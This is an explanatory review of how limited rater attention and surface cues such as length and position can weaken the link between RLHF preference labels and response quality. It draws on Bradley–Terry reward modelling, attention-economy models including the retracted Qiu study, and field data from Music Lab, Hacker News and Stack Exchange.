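# Limited rater attention and the quality of preference labels in RLHF

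## Preference labels, response quality and the question about attention

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains language models on people's choices. People read two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. A second model learns to predict those choices, and developers train the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces the method back to work on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into a model that follows instructions.

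For mathematics and programming, developers can now often replace the human judge with an automatic check of the answer. Much of what people ask for has no such check. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of an engaging story in *HelpSteer3-Preference* and note that the leading AI companies were still hiring human specialists to judge responses. A person who does this work is called a rater ("annotator" in many papers), and the choice they record is called a preference label.

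### One comparison from start to finish

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its labels. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text task they liked. At each turn they saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

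In one of these conversations, a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response tentatively suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentions mayonnaise and mustard, then claims that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) later showed this pair to new raters, one of whom chose the mayonnaise answer.

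That choice becomes a data point for the reward model, a language model whose last layer developers have replaced so that it outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and a response. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the predicted probability depends only on the difference between them. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula predicts that raters will choose A 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

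Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the response the rater chose. When A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.37 for a vote for A and 1.17 for a vote for B. A vote for A pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.31, and a vote for B pushes them together with a force of 0.69. If 69 raters in 100 choose A, the two pushes cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69) and the difference stays at 0.8. If 90 in 100 choose A, the difference widens to about 2.2.

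So the fitted difference measures how often people chose A, whatever their reasons. Bai and colleagues compared their helpfulness model's predictions with new choices and found a very close match to the formula. That is a real achievement, but it only shows how accurately the model predicts crowdworkers' choices. If most raters liked the mayonnaise answer, a well-fitted reward model would give it the higher score.

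In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model toward responses that scored well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers preferred the output of a small model trained this way to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The reinforcement-learning step can also amplify errors in the labels, because it is in effect a search for high scores.

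### What "quality" can mean

Judging whether labels track quality requires a definition of quality that is independent of the labels. A workable one is the ranking that raters would reach with full instructions, ample time and the means to check the responses. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) defines "deliberative reward" in nearly the same way, as the verdict a person would give after taking in everything relevant to the intended criterion.

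For a task with a checkable answer, this depends on correctness, such as whether a sum is right, code passes its tests, or a cited web page exists. Matters of taste are harder, because two careful readers can permanently disagree about the pace of a story without either being mistaken. Most real comparisons involve both. In the beef patties example, the choice between Cajun and teriyaki is a matter of taste, but a rater could look up the military history of mayonnaise.

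Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a more basic doubt, which is whether labels on value-laden or ambiguous comparisons measure a stable preference. They accept that labels on ordinary comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably do. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. On some questions a rater may have no view and answer only because the task requires it. This doubt limits what anyone can claim about attention. If careful raters would split 60–40 on a pair, there is no single best response for hurried raters to miss, and one can say at most that hurried raters split differently from careful ones.

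### How often raters agree

Few preference datasets include known correct answers, so researchers usually report agreement. For Anthropic's 2022 data, Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which they called poor. That figure comes from about 320 comparisons that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, and it does not measure how often crowdworkers agreed with each other. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. When de Langis and colleagues had three new people rate each of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of that data, the new choices matched the old labels 59% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported higher agreement at OpenAI, where members of a screened and trained team agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

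Later agreement figures for overall judgments are both above and below that. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement among human raters on a sample of 300 pairs. Agreement can be lower even when raters have expertise and ample time. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts from the relevant occupation spent more than an hour on average on each comparison and agreed only 71% of the time. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons from the MultiPref dataset and found that the two experts assigned to each pair disagreed on 50.1% of them. Raters could also declare a tie, so many of those disagreements were between one expert who did and another who chose a winner.

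People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants, asked again after three days, picked the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a good part of the disagreement between raters does not come from differing tastes.

These percentages depend on which responses are compared and how the labels are filtered, so none is a fixed property of human judgment. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) shows that agreement falls when the systems being compared are close in quality, so a dataset with many near-ties will show lower agreement than one with mostly easy choices. Filtering matters as much, because agreement is then measured only on the labels that remain. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset with up to five raters per response, agreement on helpfulness rose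 from 0.465 to 0.706, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, after the team removed raters it did not trust and kept the three most similar ratings for each response. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for the successor dataset, again after keeping the three closest ratings, and after dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart.

The type of question makes the largest difference to rater agreement. In *MKA* (2026), raters marked narrow factual criteria as pass or fail, such as whether a computed value was within tolerance, and agreed 99.8% of the time.

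High agreement would still not establish that the labels are right. Suppose a task has a correct answer, and raters each get it right with the same probability and make their mistakes independently. Agreement of 72.6% then fits raters who are right 84% of the time, but it fits raters who are right 16% of the time equally well, because two people who are both wrong also agree. Nobody expects raters to be that bad in general, but they might be on a particular kind of error. For example, two raters who don't check links can agree on a response whose links are broken. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts much, though they did tell them that "lying isn't helpful". They found that the workers often preferred responses containing links that did not work.

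Agreement also can't be computed when only one person has judged each pair, which was normal for much of the history of RLHF. Each comparison in Anthropic's data had a single rater, and Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, to save money. There is a reasonable argument for this. If each label is a random draw from what the whole population of raters would say, a fixed budget may go further on many different pairs than on repeated votes about a few, because the reward model averages across similar cases. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this assumption about labels as the unspoken basis of most reward modelling. But with only one label per pair, there is no way to tell a slip from a minority preference, or either of those from an error that nearly every rater would have made.

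### Where attention can run out

A person's attention can fail in exposure, which is whether they see an item, or in scrutiny, which is how closely they examine the items they see. For example, a shopper may never see a product on the fortieth page of results, or may see it but look only at its star rating.

Rating software mostly ensures exposure by selecting two responses and showing both on the screen, but scrutiny is left to the rater, who can have a lot to read. In the dataset by Wang and colleagues, the average comparison has about 2,600 characters of earlier conversation and two responses of about 1,700 characters each, or roughly a thousand words in total. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports times of ten seconds to five minutes per pair for another dataset. Ten seconds is enough to compare two one-line answers, but with two long ones it only gives a rater time to notice surface cues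 such as length, formatting or a confident tone, which may or may not go with quality.

What thin scrutiny does to the labels depends on the kind of error it produces. Xing adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula to make this precise. In place of the score difference stands

η + β × Δ

where Δ is the true difference in quality, β is the amount of attention the rater brings to that difference, and η is a default pull toward one response that owes nothing to the difference in quality, for instance toward the first position or the familiar format. The table takes a pair in which one response is clearly better (Δ = 2) and varies the other two terms. A negative η means that the default favours the worse response.

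| Attention β | Default η | Raters who choose the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | −1 | 73% |
| 0.2 | −1 | 35% |
| 0 | −1 | 27%, however large Δ is |

The drop from 88% to 60% is attenuation, in which random error moves choices toward 50–50 but raters still choose the better response more often than not. The remedy is to collect more labels. Xing derives a lower bound on the number needed to determine which response is better, and this bound grows roughly with the inverse square of attention. Cutting β to a fifth, as here, multiplies it by about nineteen.

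Attenuation also makes two different kinds of pair look the same in the labels. Raters may split nearly 50–50 on a pair because the two responses are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that few raters noticed. Xing calls the first kind "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Standard reward modelling treats both as a small difference in quality.

When many raters share a default that favours the same kind of response, their labels are biased, and collecting more labels does not remove the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which proposes an audit but does not yet report one, distinguishes this bias from random error. Errors that are independent and centred on the true preference average out as the dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction does not. In the table, the better response loses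 some votes to the bias but still wins when raters are fully attentive. When they are barely attentive, the same bias makes it lose, and adding a thousand raters would only make that wrong result more certain.

Decoupling is any weakening of the link between raters' choices and response quality, from mild attenuation to a reversed ranking. The claim that limited attention spoils preference labels can therefore mean that the labels get noisier, that they become biased, or that they stop reflecting quality. Evidence that labels get noisier does not show that they stop reflecting quality. For example, a drop in agreement late in a working day would be consistent with noise, but if raters shared a habit of rewarding length, they could agree often and still give wrong labels.

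The strongest version of the claim comes from research on online markets, where some models predict that popularity (how often people choose, share, buy or vote for an item) can diverge from quality when people have limited attention. A rater with a long queue of comparisons also has limited attention, but sees both options, is paid, follows instructions and usually doesn't know what other raters chose. Does limited attention still cause preference labels to diverge from quality, and if so, does it add noise, introduce bias or stop the labels from tracking quality?

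## Models of limited attention: how popular items can fail to be the best

The idea that attention is a scarce resource goes back to Herbert Simon. His 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", describes neighbours who bought their daughter a pair of rabbits and soon had many more. Simon argued that just as a world rich in rabbits is short of lettuce, a world rich in information is short of attention, because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. *Economics of information overload* (2015) reprints the passage, along with Simon's suggestion to his friends that they include their reading time when working out what a newspaper costs them.

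Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, retells another of Simon's examples. A foreign ministry's teletypes fell behind in eventful times, so the ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without considering whether the minister could read faster too. Caulfield also records a correction from Karl Deutsch, a speaker on the same panel, who described attention as a series of operations: noticing something, keeping track of it, interpreting it, deciding what to do, doing it and learning from the result. A person can therefore notice an item and still fail to judge its worth.

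Simon's argument was about how to divide up attention, and it does not imply that people with too little of it choose badly. He thought common sense protected them from the worst effects, citing his father's rule never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman. To explain how scarce attention can make inferior items popular, we also need an account of how people choose when they can't examine everything.

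### Stars without better talent

In a 1985 article on why a few artists earn so much more than the rest, the economist Moshe Adler argued that stars need not be more talented than other artists. Sherwin Rosen had argued in 1981 that stars are more talented, though perhaps only slightly. In his account, once recordings can bring the best singer to everybody, few people settle for the second best, so a small lead in talent becomes a very large lead in income.

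He restates his reasoning in *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005), arguing that people enjoy an artist more when they know more about her. They learn by listening, talking to friends and reading the press, and informed friends and press coverage are easier to find when the artist is already popular. Suppose several singers are equally good and each new listener picks one at random. One singer gets slightly ahead by chance. Listeners who want people to discuss her with switch to her, and her lead grows. An equally talented rival can't win them back even by charging less, because a lower price doesn't give them more people to talk to.

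This is a form of cumulative advantage, in which popular items are seen more and so become more popular. In Adler's version, popularity also makes the product more enjoyable, so listeners who follow the crowd are not making a mistake. A factual answer, by contrast, does not become more correct when more people choose it.

Adler's account also explains why less popular singers seem to deserve their lower standing. Only a listener who knew two singers equally well could compare them fairly, but most listeners know the star better, so the star sounds better to them. Adler gives the example of Albert Einstein, who arrived in New York in 1921 with a Zionist delegation led by Chaim Weizmann. Thousands of New York Jews went to the port to greet the delegation, and the newspapers reported that they had come for Einstein and relativity. Interviews followed, and Einstein became the symbol of genius,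 although according to Adler, Bohr and Schrödinger had made contributions just as great.

Popularity can also be good evidence of talent. Adler describes a rival theory by Glenn MacDonald in which performers whose early shows go badly leave the business. Audiences then have good reason to pay more for performers with a record of successful shows.

Schulze's *Superstars* reviews two attempts to test the theories on popular music, which have not settled which is right. William Hamlen measured the harmonic richness of 115 singers' voices and found that better voices sold more records, but sales rose less than in proportion to quality, whereas Rosen's theory requires them to rise more than in proportion. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox counted gold records from 1958 to 1989 and found that the share of performers with i gold records was close to 1/(i × (i + 1)), a formula that gives half of them one,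 a sixth two and a twelfth three. A snowball process produces the same distribution if buyers usually choose a record in proportion to how many earlier buyers chose it.

Schulze finds neither test conclusive. Bob Dylan did not succeed because of a rich voice, so Hamlen may have measured the wrong kind of talent. The distribution of gold records could also arise if people prefer what they regard as the highest quality but have somewhat different tastes and like some variety. A very unequal distribution of success is therefore consistent with either luck or merit.

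### Viral posts that are no better than the rest

In 2012 Lilian Weng and colleagues published a simulation of Twitter in which no post is better than any other. Simulated users receive posts in chronological order, retain them for a limited time and pass some of them on. *Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012) explains that the researchers could make attention scarcer or more abundant by changing how long users retained posts. They compared the results with real Twitter activity from late 2010 and early 2011, which included about 120 million retweets and 12.5 million users, according to The Journalist's Resource.

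The simulation produced a few viral items and many that barely spread. According to *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*, a summary from CNetS, Weng's research centre at Indiana University, competition for attention and the structure of the social network can together explain the huge differences in how widely and how long items spread. Each new post pushes older ones out of view, and most disappear before anyone repeats them. A post that a few people happen to repeat early appears in more feeds, where more people can repeat it.

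This result means that an item's virality alone doesn't show that it was better than its rivals. But the researchers left quality out of the simulation, so it cannot show that quality makes no difference on the real Twitter.

### A model in which people prefer quality

Five years later, Xiaoyan Qiu and colleagues, two of whom had worked with Weng, brought quality back into the model to test whether good items become the most popular when people prefer them but can look at only a few items. The team retracted the paper in 2019 because of errors in two of its results. The errors did not affect the model's rules, which two physicists have analysed independently.

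The simulation repeats four steps on a network of 1,000 users with about 20 connections each:

1. The computer picks a user at random.
2. With probability μ (mu), the user posts a new item, and the computer gives it a random quality between 0 and 1.
3. Otherwise the user reshares something from their feed, which holds the α (alpha) most recent messages from their connections. The probability of choosing a message is its quality divided by the total quality of all the messages in the feed.
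4. The post goes to the top of the feeds of everyone connected to that user. A feed that now has more than α messages loses its oldest one.

If a feed contains three messages with qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the user's probability of resharing is 60% for the best message, 33% for the middle one and 7% for the worst.

μ represents information load, because a high μ floods the network with new items. α represents attention, but only in the sense of exposure. The model doesn't limit scrutiny, so users weigh quality in the same way whether the feed holds three messages or thirty. Filippo Menczer, who led the project, emphasised this when the paper came out. *Study retracted* (Akpan, 2017) reports him saying that individuals don't lose their ability to recognise good information, but "the system as a whole" fails to, because people never see most of the better stories.

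To measure how well popularity matched quality, the researchers let the simulation settle, then followed each new item from its first post until it vanished from every feed. They recorded its quality and its popularity, meaning how often users had shared it. Then they calculated Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree, which compares every pair of items. A pair is concordant if the better item is also more popular, and discordant if the worse item is more popular.

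τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Suppose four items rank A, B, C, D by quality and B, A, D, C by popularity. Popularity reverses two of the six pairs (A–B and C–D) and orders the other four correctly, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and opposite rankings give −1. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in which the better item is more popular is (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds in this example.

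### Why heavier loads weaken selection

Qiu and colleagues found that τ falls as μ rises. One reason is that, under the model's rules, quality affects only which old posts people reshare. There are on average (1 − μ)/μ reshares for each new item, so when μ is high, most items disappear without being reshared, and their popularity can't reflect their quality.

Notarmuzi and Castellano (2018), in *Analytical study of quality-biased competition dynamics for memes in social media*, worked out the effect mathematically for a simplified version with one contact per user. In that version an item's quality q matters only through the product (1 − μ) × q, and the time scale on which items die out is proportional to

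1 / (1 − (1 − μ) × q)

The table shows the results of both formulas at four levels of load. The last column compares a perfect item (q = 1) with a mediocre one (q = 0.5).

| New items as a share of all posts (μ) | Average reshares per item | Time scale of the perfect item relative to the mediocre one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.17 |

The perfect item lasts about fifty times as long as the mediocre one when only one post in a hundred is new, but just 17% longer when three quarters of posts are new. Its advantage shrinks, but nothing in the model makes the worse item the likely winner.

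Light loads also have a drawback, because only a few items circulate, although they are good. Qiu and colleagues found that long feeds allow a compromise between selecting good items and keeping a variety of them.

The effect of attention is less clear-cut. If α is 1, a user can reshare only the latest message, so quality has no influence. Qiu and colleagues found that very short feeds lower τ substantially, while lengthening an already long feed helps little. Notarmuzi and Castellano found that feed length had practically no effect on the distribution of popularity and only a very weak effect on the average popularity of items of a given quality. In their formula, a longer feed extends the life of every item by the same factor, so feed length does not affect the comparison in the table. Averages can hide variation among individual items that τ captures, so the two findings are compatible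 if feed length matters mainly when feeds are very short. Even so, load seems to have a larger effect than attention on which items become popular, although the model is known for its claim about limited attention.

### Calibration and retraction

Qiu and colleagues estimated load and attention on real social media. They measured load as the share of a user's tweets and retweets that were original, which averaged about 0.75 across a million Twitter users in 2014. For attention, they counted how often people scrolled at least 500 pixels and then stopped for at least a second, which averaged about 14 times per session across about ten million sessions on Tumblr's mobile app. The two estimates come from different platforms, and a one-second pause counts as attention whether or not the person read anything.

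When every simulated user had these average values, τ was about 70% of what it would have been with very long feeds. But real users vary widely. Some post but never reshare, and some leave after looking at a few messages. When the simulation included this variation, τ dropped to 0.17 (the corrected figure), which means that the better item was more popular in about 58.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. People who scroll a long way add little to the selection of good items, so they can't make up for those who barely scroll.

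The paper, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2017, made the stronger claim that under realistic conditions low-quality information was just as likely to go viral as high-quality information. It offered this as an explanation for the amount of misinformation online. Lee, in *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted*, counts dozens of news outlets that covered it. In spring 2018, one of the researchers discovered errors in the calculations, and the team contacted the journal. According to *Widely cited study of fake news retracted by researchers* (2019), the journal deliberated for almost a year over whether to publish a correction or a retraction. The paper was retracted on 7 January 2019.

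One of the two errors was a software bug that produced a τ of 0.15 instead of 0.17. Correcting it raises the share of correctly ordered pairs from 57.5% to 58.5%, a change that would hardly have justified a retraction. The other error affected a comparison with Facebook, where articles spreading false claims had been shared about as widely as articles supporting true ones. Because the researchers had plotted the wrong data, the published graph seemed to show the model reproducing this pattern. With the correct data, the model did not reproduce it.

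The claim that low-quality items go viral as easily as good ones is therefore no longer supported, nor is the claim that limited attention is enough to explain the spread of misinformation. The other findings stand: τ falls when load rises or attention becomes very scarce, and the link between quality and popularity is weak when users vary realistically. News reports of the retraction can seem to conflict because they refer to different claims. Lee wrote that the errors invalidated the study's conclusion, while the editor's note on Akpan's article describes the main results as still valid. Menczer told Lee that finite attention was an important ingredient but did not seem sufficient by itself, at least in this model.

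τ can be this low even though good items are more likely to go viral, because it gives every pair of items the same weight. At a load of 0.75 there is only one reshare for every three items, so most pairs consist of items that hardly anyone shared, and their order is largely luck. Viral items are the few at the very top, where an advantage in quality has had many reshares in which to take effect.

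Notarmuzi and Castellano call the model "a gross oversimplification" of how items spread, for three reasons. Its distribution of popularity matches one set of Twitter hashtags but not other data. If the model is made more realistic by having users refuse items they have already seen, extremely popular items almost disappear. The shape of the network also makes hardly any difference in the model, whereas on real platforms some users have far more influence than others because of their position in the network.

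### When following the crowd helps

Qiu's simulated users can't see how popular an item is, but many websites show download counts or list the most popular items first, on the assumption that good items will rise. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) studied when that assumption holds in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*. Menczer and Alessandro Flammini worked on all three models, so the simulations come largely from one research group.

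This model has no network and no new items. It starts with a fixed set of equally popular items, each with a random quality between 0 and 1, and people choose one after another. Some of the choices depend on quality alone, with a probability proportional to it. The rest, a share that can be called b, depend only on the popularity ranking. In those cases the probability of choosing the item at rank r is proportional to

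1 / r^c

where c is the cost of searching further down the list. (The original paper uses β for b and α for c.) With 100 items and no ties, the top item gets 1% of the popularity-based choices when c is 0, because everyone picks at random. It gets 19% when c is 1, 61% when c is 2 and 83% when c is 3.

Nematzadeh and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a million choices each for every combination of b and c. They measured τ and the average quality of the items people chose. When nobody follows popularity, the average quality is about 0.67 and τ reaches 1, because the better items collect more votes over a million choices. When everybody follows popularity, quality doesn't affect any choice, so the average drops to 0.5 and τ drops to 0.

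Between these extremes, some reliance on popularity can improve the average. The best result came with c at 1 and about 40% of choices based on popularity. A person choosing by quality is not very accurate in this model, and picks an item of quality 0.5 half as often as a perfect item. But thousands of such choices put the good items near the top, and someone who picks from the top benefits from everyone else's judgment.

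Following popularity raises average quality only if the search cost, c, is moderate. If c is 0, people who follow popularity are choosing at random, and average quality falls linearly from 0.67 to 0.5 as their share grows. If c is well above 1, they choose whichever items took an early lead, before there are enough independent choices to show which items are good. In simulations with c at 2, the ranking settled early with mediocre items at the top, while with c at 1 average quality kept rising.

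Following popularity always lowered τ, though only slightly when b was small. With a high search cost, τ could stay high even when average quality was poor. Nearly all the popularity-based choices then go to a few items at the top, so only quality affects the votes for the rest, which end up in the right order. The top items may be there by accident, and they take a large share of all choices. This is the reverse of the corrected result from Qiu and colleagues, where τ was low but good items still had the advantage at the top. How well a whole ranking tracks quality can therefore differ from how good its top items are. Both matter for RLHF, because training searches for the highest-scoring responses.

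The paper is more optimistic than much of the earlier work on popularity, including an experiment in which showing people download counts kept a music site's rankings from reflecting quality. But its optimism depends on Nematzadeh and colleagues' definition of an item's quality as the probability that people choose it when they can't see its popularity. Under this definition, independent choosers can make random errors, but they can't all be wrong in the same direction. If everyone independently preferred longer articles, length would count as quality.

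### What the models assume

The models differ in how they treat quality. Adler's main case and the simulation by Weng and colleagues make all items equally good, while the other two let quality vary. They nevertheless share several assumptions about the people who choose and the market they choose in:

- Many items compete at once, and each person considers only a few. Attention limits which items people get to know, through the length of a feed, the cost of searching down a list or the time it takes to learn about an artist.
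- Earlier choices influence later ones. A reshared post appears in more feeds, a popular song moves up the ranking, and a famous singer gives her listeners more people to talk to.
- Quality is the same for everyone. No item is excellent for one person and useless for another.
- Worse items have no built-in appeal. They can win through luck and then through their lead, but the models contain no surface cue that would draw people toward them from the start.
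- People choose for themselves. Nobody pays them to judge the items, gives them instructions or checks their choices against a correct answer.

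## Experiments and field data on popularity and quality online

Simulated users follow rules set by a programmer, so the models show how popularity could diverge from quality but not whether it does among real people. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), three researchers at Columbia University, tested this with real listeners on a music website they called Music Lab. Their paper, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, reports on 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site popular with teenagers. They could listen to 48 songs by bands that almost nobody had heard of.

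### Eight runs of the same market

Visitors saw a menu of bands and song titles. When they clicked on a title, the song played, and they gave it one to five stars and then decided whether to download it for free. Visitors averaged 3.7 listens and 1.3 downloads, but the median visitor listened to one song and downloaded nothing.

The site put a fifth of the visitors in an independent group, who could not see what others had chosen. It divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where they could see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, so each world was a separate run of the same market. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group.

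They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. The second time, the songs appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) lists the results alongside its own reanalysis. Inequality is the Gini coefficient of the songs' download shares, which is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has nearly all the downloads. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds (or between two random halves of the independent group).

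| Layout | Inequality, independent group | Inequality, visible counts | Unpredictability, independent group | Unpredictability, visible counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Column, sorted by downloads in the eight worlds | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so a typical difference of 1.3 percentage points between worlds is large. A song could do well in one world and poorly in another, even though both worlds had the same songs and the same kind of people choosing them.

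Better songs were still more popular on average. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank.

Only the grid experiment isolates the effect of the counts, because everyone there saw the songs in random order. In the column experiment, people who saw counts also saw a sorted list, so either the counts or the sorting could explain the much larger effect.

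*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' displayed popularity so that unpopular songs looked like hits. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

### Trying a song and keeping it

People in Music Lab chose which song titles to click on, then decided whether to download each song after hearing it. Krumme and colleagues analysed the two decisions separately and concluded that other people's choices, shown as download counts, affected which songs people tried but not whether they kept them.

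They tested this with a simulation in which the chance of trying a song depends on the appeal of its title, its position on the screen and its current download count. Each song has a fixed chance of being kept after a listen. For the column layout, the simulation gave an inequality of 0.52 and an unpredictability of 1.2 points, compared with 0.51 and 1.3 in the real experiment. For the grid, it somewhat overestimated inequality, at 0.40 instead of 0.35.

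The close match means that an influence on listening is enough to explain most of what happened. It doesn't rule out that the counts also influenced keeping, because the simulation assumes a fixed keeping rate. In the independent group, where nobody could see the counts, Krumme and colleagues found that an attractive title did not predict whether listeners would keep the song. That result can't show whether seeing the counts affected keeping either.

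That finding does reveal a problem with the original analysis, which measures a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. That share depends partly on the song's title. A song that gets 6% of all listens and is downloaded by a fifth of its listeners gets as many downloads as one that gets 3% and is downloaded by two fifths. The two therefore count as equal in quality, even though the second is better liked by those who hear it.

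Krumme and colleagues then ran their simulated column market for 100,000 listens, about forty times as long as the real one. Downloads per 100 listens rose from about 39 to 51, so listeners were finding better songs. The differences between worlds fell to about 1% of their earlier size without visible counts, but only from about 1.2 points to 0.8 with them. Adding participants did little to undo the cumulative advantage of songs that took an early lead.

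### Votes on Reddit and Hacker News

On the news sites Reddit and Hacker News, users post links and vote on them, and the sites rank the links by votes and age. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives an example of how much luck can affect an article's score. He selected Hacker News articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three votes within half an hour of being posted. Some entered on the first page and others on the second or third, depending on what else was in the ranking at the time. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, while those that started on the second and third pages finished with medians of 5 and 4.

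Stoddard nevertheless found popularity to be a fairly good guide to quality on both sites. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if equal numbers of people saw every article, in random order and without seeing its current score. Nobody had run such a vote, so he estimated the result from records of votes and positions taken every ten minutes over about two weeks in 2014. His model is

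expected votes in ten minutes = exp(position + article + age + current score)

where each term stands for the effect of that factor. Articles move up and down the page, so the same article collects votes in several positions and each position holds many articles over time. This allows the regression to separate the effect of a good position from that of a good article.

Stoddard could check the method against Music Lab data because the independent group had chosen songs without download counts or sorting. He fitted a version of his model to the eight worlds with visible counts and used it to predict downloads in the independent group. The predictions explained 80% of the variation in downloads between songs.

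He compared quality and popularity using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, like Kendall's τ. The correlation was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in five Reddit communities, compared with 0.57 in Music Lab. Few mediocre articles were among the most popular, and few very good ones ended with low scores.

These correlations would correspond to a τ of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 if both measures followed a bell curve, well above the 0.17 in the simulation by Qiu and colleagues. But the simulation counted every post, whereas Stoddard could estimate quality only for articles that had received a reasonable amount of attention. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 of them reached the main ranking. Stoddard also cites Eric Gilbert's finding that over half of Reddit's popular images had been posted before and ignored. Good items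 can therefore fail because hardly anyone sees them, even if votes sort the items that do get attention fairly well.

Stoddard's correlations may also be somewhat too high, because he used the same votes to measure an article's popularity and estimate its quality. An article that received a few extra votes by luck would score higher on both. A mistake shared by most voters would also count as quality, as in the model by Nematzadeh and colleagues.

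On Hacker News, an article's quality had a correlation of 0.80 with its final score but only 0.49 with its estimated number of views. Weaker articles often got a good position, but the people who saw them there voted for them less. This fits Krumme and colleagues' account of Music Lab, in which popularity distorts what people look at more than what they think of it. In each of the five Reddit communities, by contrast, quality was more closely related to views than to score.

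### Position and screen space on Stack Exchange

Choosing the best of several answers to a question is closer to what raters do. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, users vote on each other's answers, and the asker can mark one as accepted. The page normally lists answers from the highest score to the lowest. In *The myopia of crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017) analysed five years of activity in 250 of these communities, including nearly 35 million votes. They used only questions with at least two answers, one of them accepted.

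The researchers predicted votes from twelve features of each answer, including the author's reputation, the number of links, how easy the text was to read, its length and its position on the page. They fitted the model separately for each number of answers per question, from two to twenty.

The two strongest predictors were position and word share, which is the answer's share of the words in all the answers to that question. Reputation, links and readability hardly mattered. Once the model included word share, the number of words had a slightly negative effect. An answer benefited from taking up more of the screen than its rivals, which suggests that voters used size as a surface cue rather than favoring longer answers for containing more information.

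Both effects grew as the number of answers increased, though for position this depends on the measure. Burghardt and colleagues divided an answer's place in the list by the number of answers, so the bottom of a short list and the bottom of a long one count as the same position. If they had counted places instead, the effect of moving down one place would have shrunk as lists grew longer. They preferred the relative measure because they were interested in how attention is shared between the top and bottom of a list.

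When there were only a few answers, the full model predicted later votes better than a model that used only the order of the answers. With enough answers, the full model's other eleven features added almost no accuracy.

The accepted mark had a similar effect. Voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, especially when there were many answers. Although the mark doesn't improve the text, voters can learn from it that the answer worked for the asker.

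These results don't show how often voters chose a worse answer because of its position. The top answers were there because earlier voters liked them, and they may well have been the best. People who vote late, when a question already has many answers, may also be less careful than those who vote early, a possibility the researchers call the "lazy voter" hypothesis. They describe their results as "consistent with, but not proof of" the idea that people take shortcuts when there is too much to evaluate.

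### Paid workers choosing the best answer

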